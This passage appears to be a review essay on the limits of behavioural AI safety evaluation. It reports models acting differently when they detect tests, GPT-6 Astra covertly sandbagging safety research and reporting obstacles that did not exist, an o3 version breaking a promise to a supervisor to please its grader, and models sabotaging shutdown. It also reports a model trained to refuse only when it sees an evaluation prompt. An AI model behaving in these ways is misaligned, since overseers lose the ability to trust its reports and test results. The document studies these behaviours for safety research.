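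Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies reflected model size, since larger models do better on most tests. Kearns's thesis tests this on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles about sarcasm, logic, dates and other topics. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. A standard analysis with five factors produced one dominant factor, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

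Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model" that makes two changes. It lets size influence the abilities, which in turn produce the scores, with some error for each task. It also converts the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. If c is the accuracy of random guessing, the converted score is essentially

log((accuracy − c) / (1 − accuracy)).

The thesis reports these shares of the variation that the tasks have in common:

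| Analysis | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72%, 16% |
| Converted scores, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Converted scores, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusion that disappears when the analysis includes size. But in the table, the dominant factor had already broken up when Kearns converted the scores, before adding size. Whether the models seem to have one main ability or several therefore depends partly on the scale used for accuracy, much as which of two hypotheses is shorter depends on the programming language. A factor that correlates with size can still be an ability. A vocabulary test, for example, measures vocabulary even though older children know more words.

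The structured model does better on the Akaike information criterion, a standard index of parsimony. The index is 2d − 2 ln ℓ for a model with d parameters and a maximum likelihood of ℓ, and lower values are better. Including size adds five parameters, which raises the 2d term by 10, but the index for the converted scores still falls by about 3,300. By this measure, the model with more parameters is more parsimonious. However, three other measures of fit got slightly worse, and the structured model used information about size that the other model did not.

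Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. He left out each task in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an existing method that compresses the scores without allowing for task-specific errors, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model won on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its lead over the existing method was not statistically significant, and one task accounts for about 70% of that lead. The poor result for size alone is more informative because it suggests that the scores reflect more than size.

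### Tests that a model can recognize

Safety scores raise a further problem, because a model may behave differently when there are signs that someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that test results then cannot establish which of several hypotheses about the model is true. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tests cover a finite set of situations.
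- The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the model responds to signs of a test.
- Two of the hypotheses predict the same behavior in every tested situation but different behavior elsewhere.

The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's questions and the model's answers. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every answer, so they give the same probability to every possible record. Therefore, no rule for judging the records can distinguish the two hypotheses better than chance.

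The third assumption does nearly all the work, and the proof would go through without any signs of a test. A model that changes its behavior at 500 words would also satisfy it if every test answer were shorter. The signs matter because they make such rivals more plausible. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without touching lava. In the tests, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. The results come from 100,000 runs of each kind:

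| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes a risky shortcut where guardrails are sparse | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "refuse" after a system prompt announcing an evaluation and "comply" after a different system prompt. The model gave the intended label every time with the original prompts, but only 15.9% of the time with reworded ones. This shows that such a model can exist, and that testers could have caught this one by varying their wording.

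Misbehavior may be harder to detect in more capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Tests can also miss failures because they don't cover the right situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during internal use. Existing evaluations had not captured these failures, and the company paused access to the model while it built new evaluations.

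### Does a preference for simplicity break the tie?

Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the result might not hold if some constraint or inductive bias determined how the model behaves outside the tests. A preference for simple hypotheses could be such a bias, because "behaves safely" is shorter than "behaves safely when there are signs of a test, and otherwise takes shortcuts".

An analyst could start with odds in favor of the first hypothesis because it is shorter. Passed tests would leave those odds unchanged, just as the 980 pairs did for correctness and length, so the analyst's choice between the two hypotheses would rest entirely on the preference for the shorter one. The theorem still holds, because it is about what behavior alone can establish.

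The analyst also needs a reason to think that training favors the shorter hypothesis. One rival hypothesis, "does whatever the grader rewards", has no extra condition. It is about as short as "behaves safely", and it predicts safe behavior in any test that rewards safety.

Testers can reduce the problem without appealing to simplicity, by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. Let I be the information, in natural units, that a model's observations carry about whether it is in a test, and let V be the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action. If tests and real use are equally common, Santos-Grueiro shows that

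V ≤ √(2I).

If the observations fully reveal whether a case is a test, I is about 0.69 and the limit is above 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. If I is 0.005, no kind of action can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. Reducing the limit to 1 point requires an I of 0.00005, which would be very hard to achieve, and a disaster that never happened in testing could still happen in one of every hundred real cases.

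### Predicting behavior in new settings

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) draw stronger conclusions from behavior by assuming more about the AI system. They assume that it acts as if it had a model of the world and chose whatever that model predicts will score highest on a known measure. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of the system's decisions in the setting where people observed it. Under these assumptions, observers can sometimes prove that the system will not make a particular decision in a new setting.

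One of their examples is a system that chooses between two treatments. In the original setting, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system will now treat patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is healthy. If treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, the overall success rates are 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1. If the reverse is true, they are 20% and 100%. The system could believe either possibility, so observers can't rule out that it will choose either treatment.

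The result changes if the original setting is more like the new one. Suppose 90% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least 90% of the time in the new setting, and treatment 0 at most 55%, so observers could be sure the system would not choose treatment 0.

These bounds hold whichever hypothesis is simplest, but they require knowing what the system is trying to maximize, which is often what a safety evaluation is meant to determine. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers cannot tell from behavior alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

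### What a model can do and what it will do

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, but researchers changed the names, comments and documentation to make one task look like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden scoring list in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

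The matched tasks show that Astra could do better at this kind of programming than its 10% score. This assumes that the new names didn't make the code harder to follow, which is plausible because the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both versions. The 16% may also understate Astra's ability, because nobody knows whether it was doing its best on those tasks either. The 10% is a reasonable measure of how much Astra will do when such a task looks like safety research, but a poor measure of how much it can do.

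Open refusals explain only a little of the six-point gap:

| Runs included | Gap |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose written reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose written reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that ethical doubts had something to do with the gap. It doesn't prove that they caused it, because the runs without doubts may have differed in other ways, such as involving less sensitive tasks.

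OpenAI calls excessive caution the simplest hypothesis for Astra's underperformance. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), suggests that the model finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, the performance gap grew by 50%, as one would expect if caution was the cause. This result is better evidence for the hypothesis than its simplicity. The company found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

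The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 also reports that in some tests, one of the graders used in this training favored responses that secretly held back help over both open refusals and full help. OpenAI could not establish whether this grader caused the behavior.

### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what people want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents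 that implied the reverse. The direction in which the two copies' coding styles differ should indicate whether the model follows the grader or users.

Both halves of this design are necessary. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a model may recognize the test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

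The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because its training had been the least effective.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

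| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model could have scored very well or very badly on an ordinary honesty test, depending on what it believed about the grader. The 9% in the last column is therefore poor evidence that it valued honesty. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader on style also grew during training, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

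According to Højmark and colleagues, training might favor this tendency because following the grader earns high scores in almost any environment. A learner biased toward rules that work in many environments could therefore favor "pleases the grader" over "serves the user", even though the two phrases are equally short.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because the documents might have failed to change those beliefs. If some documents were more convincing than others, that could favor one party, but it would not explain why the same documents had a larger effect on later versions.

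### Evidence about motives

Words like "deception" and "self-preservation" describe motives as well as behavior, so a score alone is not enough to justify using them. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim. A behavioral claim is that a model does something at a certain rate under certain conditions. A functional claim is that the behavior reliably has some effect, such as misleading people. A causal claim is about why the model does it, and it requires experiments that change the suspected cause and test other explanations.

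By this standard, OpenAI has causal evidence that the safety framing reduced Astra's work, but only weaker evidence about the motive. Højmark and colleagues have causal evidence that a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behavior, but they do not claim to know whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Gupta and colleagues give several examples of measures that responded to something other than the motive they were supposed to detect. Some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of this to unclear instructions and incentives to finish the task. Probes for deception often reacted to harmless sarcasm, or to a model reciting a deceptive line in a role, so they lacked discriminant validity. When the researchers scored one set of answers with different automated judges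 and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

In these examples, a less dramatic explanation accounted for at least part of the evidence, but researchers still have to test such explanations as they would more dramatic ones, not assume them by default. "The model was confused" is also a causal claim. Researchers could test it, for instance, by making the instructions clearer and checking whether the sabotage stops.

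Critics object that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, and that companies have used calls for more evidence to delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues agree that people sometimes have to act on weak evidence, but say that people should not describe it as strong. For example, a developer could respond to the gap between 10% and 16% by watching Astra's safety research more closely, before anyone knows why the gap exists.
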